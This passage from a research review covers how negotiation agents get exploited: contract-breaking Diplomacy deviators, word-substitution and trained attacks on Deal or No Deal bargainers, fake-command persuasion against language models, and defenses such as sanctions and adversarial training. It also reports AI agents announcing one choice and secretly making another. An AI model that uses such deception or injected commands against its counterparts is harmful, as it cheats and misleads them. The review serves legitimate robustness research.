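where π(a) is the probability that the network gives to the orders a, and the sum runs over all the orders b in R. If the network gives an attack a probability of 30% and the contract forbids it, the agent sets this to zero and scales up the rest. It does this both for its own orders and for its prediction of its partner's orders. The agent did not learn to trust its partner from human games or from experience, because the zero is an assumption that its designers made.

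The assumption is correct when contracts are binding, as they often were for earlier Diplomacy programs. *Agent Madoff* (2019) describes an agent for a framework in which players could not break deals. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020), which also studied binding contracts, notes that agreements covering every eventuality "trivialize trust".

### Agents that agree and then break the agreement

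Kramár and colleagues next removed the enforcement but left the honest negotiators unchanged. Their opponents, called deviators, make and accept offers as the honest negotiators do and differ only in the orders they give afterwards.

The Simple Deviator chooses its orders as if there were no contract, and does not expect its partner to keep the contract either. The Conditional Deviator assumes that its partner will keep the contract, then compares the best orders it can find with the best orders the contract allows. It breaks the contract if doing so is worth even slightly more.

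Suppose France and Germany agree that the German army in Munich will go to Tyrolia and the French army in Burgundy will go to Belgium. France then knows that Munich will be empty and can move in. Diplomacy players normally have to guess each other's orders, but under Propose-Choose an honest partner's orders are all in the contract. France learns less from a peace contract, though it does guarantee that Germany won't attack.

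The tests covered every mix from one to six deviators among the seven players, with the rest negotiating honestly, and included 10,000 games for each mix. The Simple Deviator did significantly better than the honest agents, and the Conditional Deviator won two to three times as often as they did. If a lone deviator wins three times as often as each of its six opponents, it wins a third of all games, while an equal share would be one in seven.

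This large gain is partly due to the honest agents never changing their behavior after a betrayal, so the same deviator can sign a new contract with the same victim on the next turn and break that one too. On the other hand, the deviators offer the same mutually beneficial contracts as an honest agent would, whereas a skilled liar would look for contracts that leave the partner exposed.

The honest agents' rule for proposing peace has a related flaw, because it doesn't account for the other player breaking the peace. Suppose peace adds 4 percentage points to an agent's chance of winning if the partner keeps it, and subtracts 8 if the partner breaks it. The agent should want this peace only if the partner is more than two-thirds likely to keep it. The honest agents in effect set this probability to 100%, so they ignore the possible 8-point loss.

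### Refusing to deal and fighting back

Kramár and colleagues tested two defenses. In both, an agent negotiates honestly until another player breaks a contract with it, then treats that player differently for the rest of the game. Binary Negotiators refuse all further deals with the deviator. Sanctioning Agents also try to make it lose, by choosing the orders that maximize

Vᵢ − αVⱼ,

where Vᵢ is the agent's own chance of winning, Vⱼ is the deviator's, and α sets how much the agent cares about punishment. Kramár and colleagues used α = 1.

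Refusing to deal with Conditional Deviators greatly reduced their advantage and in some mixes of agents reversed it, though they could still keep an advantage when there were few Binary Negotiators. Punishment worked better. When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered deviators, the deviators won much less often than the Sanctioning Agents. Neither defense puts an agent at a disadvantage among honest players, since a defender behaves like an ordinary negotiator until someone betrays it.

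These results support the complaint that Cicero invites betrayal by hardly ever retaliating. They may understate the value of retaliation, because only the victim reacts. The other players don't learn about the betrayal and will still sign contracts with the deviator, whereas people would warn each other.

Punishment also hurts the punisher. With α = 1, a Sanctioning Agent will accept any loss to itself as long as the deviator loses more. For example, it might choose orders that lower its own chance of winning by 3 percentage points and the deviator's by 4. Since the seven players' chances add up to 100%, the other five gain a combined 7 points without doing anything. Each player would therefore prefer that someone else did the punishing, a problem that *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) also describes in its study of language models that can pay to punish one another. The punisher's loss grows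 when several players break their contracts, because a Sanctioning Agent then tries to hurt all of them at once.

Kramár and colleagues call a population of Sanctioning Agents only a near-equilibrium because its members have some incentive to stop punishing or to break contracts themselves. Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, write that this incentive could gradually erode cooperation, and suggest that agents may need to meet again in later games or carry a reputation from one game to the next.

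The tendency to punish was also programmed in, and other agents may not develop it on their own. In experiments where people contribute to a shared fund, letting them pay to punish each other raises final-round contributions by about 12 tokens. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that the same option slightly lowered contributions from language-model agents. The amount of punishment an agent received was almost uncorrelated with the amount it gave in the next round (correlations between −0.13 and 0.12).

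Enforcement may be more reliable where it is possible. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared eight arrangements, including costly sanctions, in a simulated market with 18 language-model agents. The best was mediation, in which a neutral program carries out trades for agents that hand them over. Diplomacy has no such mediator, so its players must rely on threats and judgment.

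### Deviators that wait for the right moment

A Conditional Deviator breaks contracts for tiny gains, so it provokes punishment early in the game. Kramár and colleagues therefore built a Learned Deviator, which keeps its contracts until a betrayal looks both profitable and safe. It measures profit as the immediate gain from breaking the contract. For safety it uses

ψ = min(Vⱼ, 1 − Vᵢ − Vⱼ),

where Vᵢ is the deviator's own chance of winning and Vⱼ is that of its strongest contract partner. A low ψ means that betrayal is fairly safe. If the deviator has a 45% chance and its partner 5%, then ψ is 0.05 because the partner is too weak to do much harm. If the partner instead has 50%, ψ is again 0.05. The two are then the only serious contenders, so the partner would fight the deviator anyway.

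Once the gain is above one threshold and ψ is below another, the agent turns into a Conditional Deviator. It is "learned" only in the sense that the researchers tried many pairs of thresholds against six Sanctioning Agents and looked for the best. With those settings, it performed as follows:

| Learned Deviator against six Sanctioning Agents | Peace contracts | Contracts that fix every order |
|---|---|---|
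| Wins compared with each Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% more | 1.0% more |
| Contracts it honored | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of betrayal | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a betrayal | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Share of games with a betrayal that it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |

Sanctions removed nearly all of the gain from betrayal. Promise-breakers still won 1.7% more often than each opponent, which means they won about 14.5% of games instead of 14.3%. Even this difference may be due to chance, since each pair of thresholds had over 40,000 games, and 40,000 games would give the ratio of win rates a standard error of roughly 1.4%. The researchers also picked the best result from many, which tends to exaggerate it.

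The Learned Deviator won more than half of the games in which it betrayed someone, but this does not show that betraying caused the wins, because it betrays only when its partners can do little in response, and by then it is often already winning.

The deviator's 99.8% rate of honoring contracts also overstates how far a partner can trust it, because it chooses which contracts to break by how much it gains. A partner who sees only the overall rate would conclude that the agent is almost perfectly honest, and would be unprepared for the breaches that matter most. The low rates of broken commitments in Cicero's games with people call for the same caution.

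The deterrent may also depend on long games. These betrayals came after more than 80 turns on average, while Cicero's simulated games had 16 turns with negotiation. Victims in a short game have less time to punish, so a deviator could probably betray more often without doing worse. An attacker that considered more than two features of the position might also find better opportunities to betray.

### Assumed commitment and spurious links

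The honest negotiators and the imitation model both trusted too much, but in different ways. The negotiators wrongly treat a real agreement as binding on the other player. The imitation model acted on Russia's false thanks for an agreement that did not exist, because it had learned a spurious link between thanks and moves.

Russia's trick would be impossible under either formal protocol, because an agreement exists only if both players chose it, and players cannot send messages claiming otherwise. A player also couldn't flood an agent with friendly chatter, because a player can send each partner only one proposal per turn.

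A broken promise can hurt both kinds of agent. It can also hurt a sensible player who knew the risk, accepted a good bet and was unlucky. If researchers test an agent only by making promises and breaking them, its losses won't show which mistake it made. Other tests would separate the two, assuming that both agents can read ordinary messages:

| Test | Agent that assumes agreements bind | Agent with spurious links |
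|---|---|---|
| Make a real agreement, then break it | Loses | Loses |
| Thank the agent for an agreement it never made | Ignores the claim | May act as if it had agreed |
| Send many friendly messages without proposals | Does not change its orders | May treat the sender better |
| Make a real agreement in words that people never use | Relies on it | May not react |

Results from language models show why these extra tests matter. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five agents play several games in which everyone announced a choice and then acted privately. In one game, diners split the bill equally, so each does better by ordering the expensive dish, but all would be better off if everyone ordered the cheap one. When one Llama-4-Maverick agent played with four copies of Claude Opus 4.6, the Claude agents announced cheap orders and then placed expensive ones,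 while Llama ordered the cheap dish. Llama earned an average of 0.02 per round, and the Claude agents earned 2.62 each. The gap lasted for all ten rounds, although the agents saw everyone's actual orders after each round.

Shi and colleagues conclude that Llama behaved as if announcements were commitments, which would make it similar to the honest negotiators. But Llama was trained on a huge amount of human text, so it could equally have learned that people tend to go along with a friendly call to keep the bill low. Or it may order the cheap dish by default. In all-Llama groups, the agents announced expensive orders but still ordered cheaply almost every time, which is hard to reconcile with taking announcements literally. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the announcements while keeping the other diners' orders the same.

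The two mistakes also need different remedies. Designers can correct an assumed commitment by changing a rule, for example by replacing the assumed zero probability that the partner will break the contract with an estimate. A spurious link is spread across a network's parameters, so there is no single rule to change. Sanctions would not help either, because a player who sends false thanks has not broken any agreement, so neither defense would be triggered.

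## Adversarial bargainers in the Deal or No Deal item-division game

The promise-breakers in Diplomacy followed rules that researchers wrote. An attacker can also find its own tricks by practicing against an agent or by searching for wording that changes the agent's decision. This takes thousands of conversations, so researchers have tried it in Deal or No Deal, a much shorter two-player game that usually ends after six or seven messages.

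### The game and the agents

Two players divide a set of five to seven items (books, hats and balls). Each player has private values for the items, and the whole set is worth 10 points to each player. No division gives both players 10 points. The players exchange messages, then separately enter the division they think they agreed on. If the entries match, each player scores the value of the items they receive. If not, both score zero. After ten turns they may also give up, and both then score zero.

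Suppose two players are dividing one book, four hats and one ball. Player A values the book at 1 point, each hat at 1 and the ball at 5. Player B values the book at 2, each hat at 1 and the ball at 4. If A takes the ball and B takes everything else, A scores 5 and B scores 6. If A also takes the hats, A scores 9 and B scores 2. Both divisions total 11 points, the highest possible, so moving the hats from one player to the other changes only how the points are split.

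Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 conversations between people, of which 80% ended in a deal. They paid workers 15 cents per conversation, plus five cents for a maximal score. *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents* (Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2021) points out that poor incentives can lead crowd workers to choose short, easy negotiations. An agent trained to imitate them would learn to settle quickly too.

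The imitation agent has two parts. One writes messages by predicting what a person would write next. The other reads the finished conversation and enters the division

o* = argmax ∏ᵢ p(oᵢ | conversation, own values),

where each oᵢ is the number of items of one type that one player receives, and the maximum runs over all divisions that give every item to exactly one player. Lewis and colleagues did not train this second part on conversations in which the two people had entered different divisions, so it learned only from successful deals.

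To get a stronger bargainer, they let a copy of the agent practice against the original, which stayed fixed, for 4,086 conversations. Each word the copy wrote received the credit

γ^(T−t) × (r − μ),

where r is its score in that conversation, μ its average score so far, t the position of the word and T the length of the conversation. With γ at 0.95, words near the end counted most. Training made words with positive credit more likely. Another version also looked ahead, simulating how the conversation might continue after each message it could send.

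| Agent | Score against the imitation agent | Deals | Score against people | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation agent | 5.4 to 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement-trained agent | 7.1 to 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Reinforcement-trained agent with look-ahead | 8.3 to 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning raised the agent's score against the imitation agent by 1.7 points and lowered its score against people by 0.4. One reason is that agents trained this way often rephrased the same demand every turn. The imitation agent tended to give in, whereas people often preferred to walk away with nothing. This is another case where success against imitation agents is weak evidence of success against people.

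Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Be Selfish, But Wisely* that imitation agents learn to accept almost any deal because 80% of the human conversations they imitate end in one. In their example, an agent that valued the only hat at 7 points accepted a deal that left it with two books worth nothing to it and gave its opponent 8 points.

The agent with look-ahead also tended to begin messages with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counteroffer. Lewis and colleagues suggest that it had learned from human conversations that these phrases come near the end, and that the other player rarely keeps bargaining afterwards. This would be a spurious correlation much like the one behind the false thanks in Diplomacy. People write "I agree" because the two sides have reached an agreement, which is also why the other player stops bargaining. Human partners found it frustrating to receive the phrase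 when there was no agreement. Lewis and colleagues did not measure how often the tactic worked on the imitation agent.

### Training an attacker and searching for wording

In *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Dialogue Systems*, Cheng, Wei and Hsieh (2019) tested how badly an opponent could beat these agents. They trained the imitation agent and the reinforcement-trained agent with the original code, then ran each attack in 2,000 random scenarios.

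Cheng and colleagues trained an attacker without access to the target's parameters. It learned by bargaining with the target, and its reward after each conversation was its own score minus the target's. In a simpler attack, they collected the last sentences from conversations in which an attacker had done well and inserted them into new conversations after three turns.

Other attacks had full access to the target. The attacker first drafted an ordinary message. A program then found the word whose removal would help the attacker most, tried every word in the vocabulary in its place, and kept the one that pushed the target furthest toward a bad division. It changed only two words per message to keep the sentence readable. In one version, the message also had to make the target end the conversation immediately. In another, the target replied first and then the attacker ended the conversation.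 The strongest attack tried both at every turn and sent an ordinary message if neither worked.

The table gives the attacker's average lead in points:

| Attacker | Against the imitation agent | Against the reinforcement-trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement-trained agent | 2.68 | 0.05 |
| Reused sentences | −0.13 | −1.19 |
| Trained attacker | 4.25 | 2.32 |
| Wording search, target ends the conversation | 5.40 | 4.95 |
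| Wording search, target replies first | 2.81 | 0.77 |
| Both searches, otherwise a reused sentence | 5.62 | 5.70 |
| Both searches, otherwise an ordinary message | 5.83 | 5.78 |

The first row is needed to judge the others because the ordinary reinforcement-trained agent, which wasn't designed as an attacker, already beat the imitation agent by 2.68 points. Lewis and colleagues' agent with look-ahead led by 4.1, almost as much as the trained attacker. The reinforcement-trained agent's 2.68-point lead was over the imitation agent, and it started out about even against a copy of itself. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the attacks as turning that 2.68-point advantage into a deficit of 5.76.

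The attacker's reward counts a point taken from the target as much as a point gained, so the attacker can do well by spoiling the deal for both sides. In conversations that ended in a deal, the ordinary reinforcement-trained agent averaged about 8.1 points and the imitation agent 5.1. When the trained attacker played the imitation agent instead, the averages were 8.3 and 4.0. The attacker thus scored only 0.2 points more than the ordinary agent had, while the imitation agent scored about one point less. Against the reinforcement-trained agent, the attacker gained about 0.5 points and the target lost 1.8. A bargainer who cares only about its own points would therefore have less reason to attack than the attacker's leads suggest.

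Cheng and colleagues conclude that the reinforcement-trained agent is more robust because it learned to do more than mimic people. The trained attacker's results support this, but the two targets did almost equally badly against the strongest attack. This is probably because reinforcement learning rewarded the agent for the words it wrote, while how it interpreted the final deal still came mainly from imitating people, and the wording search attacks that interpretation directly.

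The reused sentences were the only fixed messages in the study, so their failure matters for scripted persuasion. They did worse than ordinary bargaining against both targets. Cheng and colleagues explain that item values and earlier messages differ too much between conversations. An offer of only the book, for example, may be a clever trick in one scenario but give the target a good deal in another. However, their description suggests that they inserted the sentences at random, which would make this a weak test. A script that chose sentences to suit the items might have done better.

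### "Take book you get rest"

In one conversation with the reinforcement-trained agent, the trained attacker was player A and the item values were those in the example above. The attacker asked for the hats and two balls, although there was only one ball. The target replied that it needed the balls and the hat. The attacker then wrote "take book you get rest", and the target answered "deal". But the target entered a division that gave it only the book, and lost by 9 points to 2.

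The most natural way to complete the sentence is "I take the book, you get the rest", which would have given the target 8 points and the attacker 1. If the attacker was instead telling the target to take the book and promising it the rest as well, the target would have received everything. "Deal" was an excellent answer in either case. The target's mistake was to then enter the division that would follow from "You take the book, I get the rest".

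The clearest problem here is poor language understanding. The sentence contains the words of a common closing offer but lacks the grammar that shows who gets what. A model that relies on familiar phrases could easily misread the division, and this one learned its English from a few thousand short conversations. In Lewis and colleagues' tests, 76% of the messages that the imitation agent wrote to a copy of itself appeared word for word in the training data.

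The target may have said "deal" partly because of a spurious correlation. People usually make an offer that settles everything after their positions have moved closer, which also makes the other side likely to accept. The attacker made its offer after a single exchange of conflicting demands. If the target accepted because the message looked like a closing offer, it relied on a correlation that didn't hold here. This conversation can't show whether that happened, because the offer, taken literally, was worth accepting.

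Sending the target two clearer messages at the same point would help distinguish between the explanations. One would be "I take the book and you get the rest", worth 8 points to the target, and the other "You take the book and I get the rest", worth 2. If the target answered "deal" to both, it would be responding to the form of the offer. If it accepted only the good offer and entered the right division, the problem with the original sentence would be its missing words.

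The wording search produced different mistakes. In one scenario, the attacker wrote "i need the balls and fine book", and the target ended the conversation and gave away everything, including a hat the message did not mention, for a score of 10 to 0. Bargainers often use "fine" to accept an offer, so the word may have acted as a false signal of agreement. In another scenario, the attacker wrote "i want reasonable balls and book", and the target gave it exactly those items and scored nothing. The target had apparently understood the demand but did not bargain over it.

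Kwon and colleagues offer better evidence that the weakness does not come only from language. Their agents played the same game without sentences, using five kinds of moves: propose, insist, agree, disagree and end. Imitation agents were still passive, and reinforcement-trained agents still pressed unfair proposals on their partners. The main imitation agents had learned from deliberately narrow data with too many agreements, but another, trained on the full set of human conversations, also scored lower on average than the 101 people it played. Understanding every message perfectly would therefore not be enough to make an imitation agent bargain well.

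### Attackers that always got a deal

Under the normal rules, the attacker might have scored zero in the conversation about the book, because both players would have claimed the book if the attacker had entered the division it seemed to offer. Cheng and colleagues removed this risk by giving the attacker whatever the target did not choose for itself. Every conversation with an attacker therefore ended in a deal, compared with 90% of the ordinary agent's conversations with the imitation agent and 76% of those with its copy.

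This rule lets the attacker gain from any misunderstanding by the target. Under the normal rules, the attacker would have to predict the target's entry, and the example scenario has 20 possible divisions. An attacker with full access could calculate the entry if it also knew the target's values. The trained attacker would have to learn to guess it, and confusing messages would make that harder.

The strongest attacker averaged 8.73 points against the reinforcement-trained agent, while an ordinary opponent averaged 5.05, including conversations without a deal. If the attacker averaged 8.73 whenever it reached a deal, it would need a deal at least roughly 58% of the time to beat the ordinary opponent's score. The trained attacker would need one about 71% of the time. Against the imitation agent, these figures rise to 82% and 87% because an ordinary opponent already scores well. The strongest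 attacker could fail to reach some deals and still do better than an ordinary opponent, but the trained attacker's advantage could easily disappear.

Disagreement would have left the target with 0 points instead of 2, but it would also have kept the attacker from profiting. That threat gives an opponent a reason to make acceptable offers. People refuse bad offers even when they lose points by doing so, as the low rate of deals with the most aggressive agent shows. The attacks are therefore a better measure of how far a message can distort the target's decision than of what an opponent could earn in the real game.

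To study what an agent can learn when refusal is possible, Chawla and colleagues trained a selfish agent in the usual way, then trained a second agent against it, giving both zero points if they had no deal after 20 messages. In about 100 conversations per agent, people walked away from the first agent 19.8% of the time and from the second 9.7% of the time. The second agent scored about the same as the first, but its human partners averaged more points (6.18 instead of 4.70).

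### Training against the attacker

Cheng and colleagues then tried to make the reinforcement-trained agent more robust by alternating between two steps. They trained the target for a while, then trained the attacker against the new target, and repeated this until neither changed much. In symbols, they aimed for

min over θ_target of max over θ_attacker of (S_attacker − S_target),

where each θ stands for an agent's parameters and each S for its score. This is a form of adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks against it. Only the trained attacker took part, so the wording searches test whether the protection carries over to other attacks.

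| Attacker's lead | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement-trained agent | 0.05 | −0.13 |
| Reused sentences | −1.19 | −2.66 |
| Trained attacker | 2.32 | −1.80 |
| Wording search, target ends the conversation | 4.95 | 4.52 |
| Wording search, target replies first | 0.77 | −1.77 |
| Strongest attack | 5.78 | 3.98 |

The protection carried over only partly. The trained attacker went from winning by 2.32 points to losing by 1.80, but the strongest attack still won by almost 4. Cheng and colleagues say that messages that make the target end the conversation became much harder to find, but the search for them still found enough to keep most of its lead.

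When the new agent negotiated with the ordinary reinforcement-trained agent, the share of conversations that ended in a deal rose from 76% to 92%, and both sides scored about 1.5 points more. The new agent therefore did not become safer by refusing to deal. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the training improved its reading comprehension. That fits the higher deal rate, because both sides must understand the conversation in the same way to reach a deal.

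The trained attacker lost to the new target by 1.80 points on average, even though it outscored the target in 62.6% of conversations, only slightly less than before (69.4%). Since scores are whole numbers, it must have lost the remaining conversations by an average of at least 6.5 points. Perhaps it kept using a trick that now sometimes backfired badly.

It is also unclear whether Cheng and colleagues trained a completely new attacker against the finished agent. If they used the one from the alternating training, the −1.80 result shows only that the target had learned to handle that opponent. The hardened version of KataGo also beat the attack it was trained on, until Tseng and colleagues trained the attacker further. The strongest attack is a fairer test in this respect because it searches for new wording against each target.

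Kwon and colleagues improved an agent's practice partner. When the agent made moves unfamiliar to the partner, an expert took over from the partner, which then trained on the expert's moves. The partner could learn to reject repeated unfair demands, so making them no longer helped the agent. In negotiations with people, the resulting agent balanced its own score and efficient deals better than agents trained in the usual ways. The expert was a model trained on more varied human conversations, so this does not show how well the method would work with human experts.

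### Attacks on larger models

These results describe small neural networks from 2017 to 2021, and their exact numbers are of little use for judging current systems. Later work on language models suggests which parts of the problem depended on the models' size.

In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a much larger model, play the same game. At first, it reached a valid deal with a copy of itself only 6.8% of the time. After ten rounds of training on its own better-scoring conversations, it reached a deal 96.4% of the time, and its average score had risen from 0.4 to 5.8. It improved mostly by following the rules and no longer inventing items or contradicting itself. The training did not teach it strategy, since later versions scored no better than earlier ones in games with people that ended in a deal.

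Liao and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5 on 300 of the original human conversations. The trained model averaged 4.8 points against people, while Lewis and colleagues' small imitation agent averaged 4.7. The two studies recruited and paid people differently, so the scores are only loosely comparable, but GPT-3.5's better English did not obviously make imitation a better bargaining strategy. Liao and colleagues did not test the model against an attacker.

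*Game-theoretic LLM* (2024) gave stronger language models a procedure for fair bargaining, in which the model estimates the other player's values from the offers they reject, then looks for divisions in which neither side would prefer the other's share. When two copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet both used the procedure, they always reached a deal. When only the first player used it, that player averaged 4.88 points and the other 6.57. The second player did better without any special trick, because it wasn't trying to be fair. The paper also warns that the estimates are vulnerable to deception. For example, an opponent could reject a good offer to make its values look different. This weakness comes from the procedure's assumption that opponents are rational in a particular way, so a model could have it without being trained to imitate recorded games.

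Trained attackers still succeed against some newer models. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used a related game in which two players divide ten coins over ten rounds. Each player secretly receives rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message, and then both say how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests.

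Piche and colleagues trained a small attacker model against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to use little reasoning. The attacker learned to make false claims, such as that scissors beat rock and it should therefore get the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims, although it could have checked them against the ordinary rules of rock, paper, scissors. In one example they examined, its reasoning covered arithmetic but not whether its opponent was deceiving it. A single training run against GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, gave a similar result. The false thanks in Diplomacy also worked on a target that had the information to reject them.

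They also trained agents to respond to how an opponent treats them. At each step t, the agent's training credit is

Aₜ + βγ Bₜ × Σ_{k<t} γ^(t−k) Aₖ,

where A measures how much better than usual the agent did, B measures the same for its opponent, and β sets the strength of the second term. If the agent has recently done badly, the sum is negative and training favors moves that hurt the opponent. If it has done well, training favors moves that help. The agents learned to cooperate, punish greed and then forgive it, much like the retaliation that Kramár and colleagues had programmed into their Diplomacy agents.

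Piche and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the finished agents, a check that the earlier study omits or does not clearly report. The attacker could not exploit them and learned to cooperate instead. Training by reward has also helped in price bargaining. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a trained buyer kept a positive surplus against sellers who begged or insulted it.

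However, the method was unreliable. Two of the eight training runs ended with agents that were simply greedy, and all three attempts with a different language model failed. The game also makes retaliation unusually easy, because it reveals both hands after every round and lets the victim respond in the next one. In Deal or No Deal, the players meet once and never learn each other's values, so an agent would have to recognize the trick before agreeing to the deal.

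## Language models as players under scripted persuasion

General language models such as GPT-OSS-120B are usually not trained specifically on records of the game they are playing. They learn from general text and are then rewarded for following instructions and giving answers people like. When such a model does what another player's message urges, the cause may be this later training rather than a learned link between game messages and moves.

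### Instruction-following and spurious links

Suppose a language model playing England receives Russia's false thanks and then makes the convoy to Belgium. It may have treated the message as an instruction, or it may tend to go along with whoever is talking to it. Or it may have learned the same spurious link as Cicero's imitation model. A model could learn such links without training on recorded games, because general text includes discussions of Diplomacy.

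The cause matters because the remedies differ. Developers can train a model to distinguish its own instructions from text written by other players, but this would do little about a spurious link. A few changes to the false thanks would help to separate the two:

| Change to the test | If the model follows instructions | If it has a spurious link |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the thanks with a blunt order to make the same move | Still gives in | Gives in less often |
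| Tell the model beforehand that other players' messages are not instructions | Gives in less often | Still gives in |
| Use the same order for a move that players rarely discuss | Still gives in | Rarely gives in |

An agreeable model would be harder to identify because it might ignore a blunt order but accept a polite request, even after being told that it does not have to obey anyone.

### Turkey's six strategies

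*Democratizing Diplomacy* tested scripted persuasion on language models directly. The test used a Diplomacy position from spring 1920 in which every other player regarded Turkey as an enemy. Mistral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, played all six opponents. Another model played Turkey and had one negotiation phase to improve its relationships.

The researchers chose Turkey's persuasion strategy in advance: reason, a sincere apology, a lie, an appeal to empathy, an appeal to fairness, or a message posing as a command that the recipient had to obey. The model playing Turkey worded most of its messages itself. The researchers ran 20 trials per strategy and repeated the experiment with different models as Turkey.

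After negotiating, each opponent rated its relationship with Turkey on a five-step scale from "Enemy" to "Ally". Any move away from "Enemy", even to "Unfriendly", counted as a success.

Fake commands succeeded 31% of the time and lies 11%. Apologies and lies both did markedly better than reason, empathy and fairness, which achieved very little. The paper also reports that fake commands succeeded about as often as the best other strategy but changed relationships more than twice as much. These results are consistent if apologies worked nearly as often as fake commands, and therefore much more often than lies.

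Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were the most persuasive models when playing Turkey. GPT-4.1-mini hardly changed any relationships unless it used the fake command. This is good evidence that the other players were following an instruction, because the command worked even for an otherwise unpersuasive model and nothing like it would normally appear in a Diplomacy game.

The success of apologies is harder to explain. An apology contains no new information about the board, so a model might accept it just because the model is agreeable. Or the model may have learned to follow apologies with forgiveness, since the two often appear in that order in ordinary writing. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also lacks a control in which Turkey says nothing, although the poor results of three strategies suggest that opponents rarely became less hostile on their own.

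The study's main limitation is that it measured stated relationships, not orders. An opponent that now rated Turkey "Unfriendly" could still attack Turkey on the same turn. The ratings appear in the model's later prompts, so they may influence its moves, but the study did not measure whether they did.

In another experiment in the paper, the researchers used GPT-4o to identify promises made by four models playing France and to judge whether each model's next orders kept them. Mistral-Small broke 76% of its promises to support another player's units and 78% of its promises of joint attacks. Some of these may have been mistakes, since small models often give invalid support orders and a failure to act also counted as a broken promise.

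In two example games, models gave up ground after a threat. In one, Kimi-K2 played France and demanded that Italy, played by the smaller model Devstral-Small, withdraw its armies from Tyrolia and Venice. Italy complied, and France later invaded anyway. In the other, Kimi-K2 played Turkey and gave in when Russia, played by OpenAI's o3, demanded Constantinople in return for a ceasefire. Russia took Ankara as well and had eliminated Turkey by the fall of 1905. However, the threatening players had armies nearby, so the messages may not be why the models gave up ground.

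A better version of the persuasion study would count the next turn's attacks on Turkey, with and without each message. Since the researchers can already replay a saved position many times, they would mainly need to let the turn finish and record the orders.

### Hidden adversaries in a simulated city

*CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) measured where agents went after hearing misleading advice. It simulated a simplified New York City in which 150 navigators each tried to reach a destination and 100 adversaries tried to send them past billboards. Navigators did not know whether an agent they met was an adversary. All the agents started as copies of Qwen3-4B, a small language model.

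The adversaries wrote their own messages, with instructions to invent convincing reasons for a detour and hide their purpose. Sinha and colleagues then trained both sides over repeated rounds on examples of good and bad behavior from the simulations, plus additional examples written by a larger model. The share of navigators reaching their destination rose from 46.0% to 57.3% in the best round. In the safest round, 70.7% still visited a billboard, down from 76.0% before training.

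Among navigators that first rejected a harmful suggestion, 84.6% were later manipulated. This sounds like proof that persistence wears agents down, but the definition of manipulation is very broad. A navigator counts as susceptible if it visits any billboard location at any point, whether or not an adversary suggested going there. Many navigators did so without meeting an adversary at all:

| Meetings with adversaries | Navigators | Visited a billboard | Reached their destination |
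|---|---|---|---|
| None | 317 | 49.5% | 64.4% |
| One | 295 | 56.6% | 57.6% |
| Several | 888 | 94.8% | 38.6% |

Overall, about 85% of the navigators that met an adversary visited a billboard. The 84.6% figure is almost the same, so rejecting the first suggestion seems to be a poor predictor of what a navigator does later. Adversaries may not have caused all of these visits, since a single meeting was associated with an increase of only 7 percentage points, which could be chance.

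The jump after several meetings looks more serious, but it may partly reflect longer journeys. A navigator that gets lost has more time to meet adversaries and more chances to pass a billboard, even if it ignores everything the adversaries say. The analysis compares existing journeys, so it can't separate the effect of journey length from that of persuasion. Researchers could separate them by restarting the same journeys with the adversaries silent.

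Navigators immediately followed bad advice, going straight to the suggested billboard, only about 7% of the time. If each suggestion had an independent 7% chance of success, five suggestions would work at least once in about 30% of cases, far below 94.8%. Adversaries could still have influenced navigators indirectly, because a navigator who first went elsewhere and reached the billboard a few moves later would count as having resisted.

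Navigators also followed only 12% to 17% of the helpful suggestions they got from each other, so the low rate of immediate compliance doesn't show good judgment either. They ignored most advice, good or bad, much as Cicero may have done with its human allies.

When a navigator met an adversary, its prompt instructed it to choose the next place while "incorporating the ideas of the person you interacted with". The prompt contained no warning that this person might be lying, and no mention of billboards. A navigator that accepted a detour was therefore partly following its instructions. Repeating the simulation without this instruction would show how much of the effect depends on it.

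### Models trained on human Werewolf games

Some language models train on recorded games, which makes them closer successors to Cicero's imitation model. The best example plays Werewolf, a game in which a few players are secretly werewolves. The werewolves kill someone each night, and each day all the players talk and vote on whom to eliminate. One villager, the Seer, can check each night whether one player is a werewolf. A werewolf can claim to be the Seer and accuse an innocent player.

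Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent KTO*, collected 331 games from 17 experienced players, who also wrote down the reasons for their decisions. They used these games, along with guides to the game's terms and strategies, to train language models by imitation. They then improved the models by having them play with a varied group of other models and labeling individual decisions as good or bad. The final model won an average of 61% of its games against other models, compared with about 55% for the version trained only by imitation. It also won 12 of 20 games against teams of experienced human players.

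Ye and colleagues noticed that models trained only by imitation or self-play can become rigid, a weakness that resembles reliance on a spurious correlation. One model played well when two players claimed to be the Seer, but much worse when only one did or when more than three did. This is probably because expert games usually have one true claim and one false one, so the model learned how to respond to that pattern.

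Opponents can control this pattern. The games had nine players, three of them werewolves. If all three werewolves claim to be the Seer alongside the real one, there are four claims, and if none of them does, there is usually just one. A team that knew about the weakness could choose whichever number of claims confused the villagers most, without needing clever wording.

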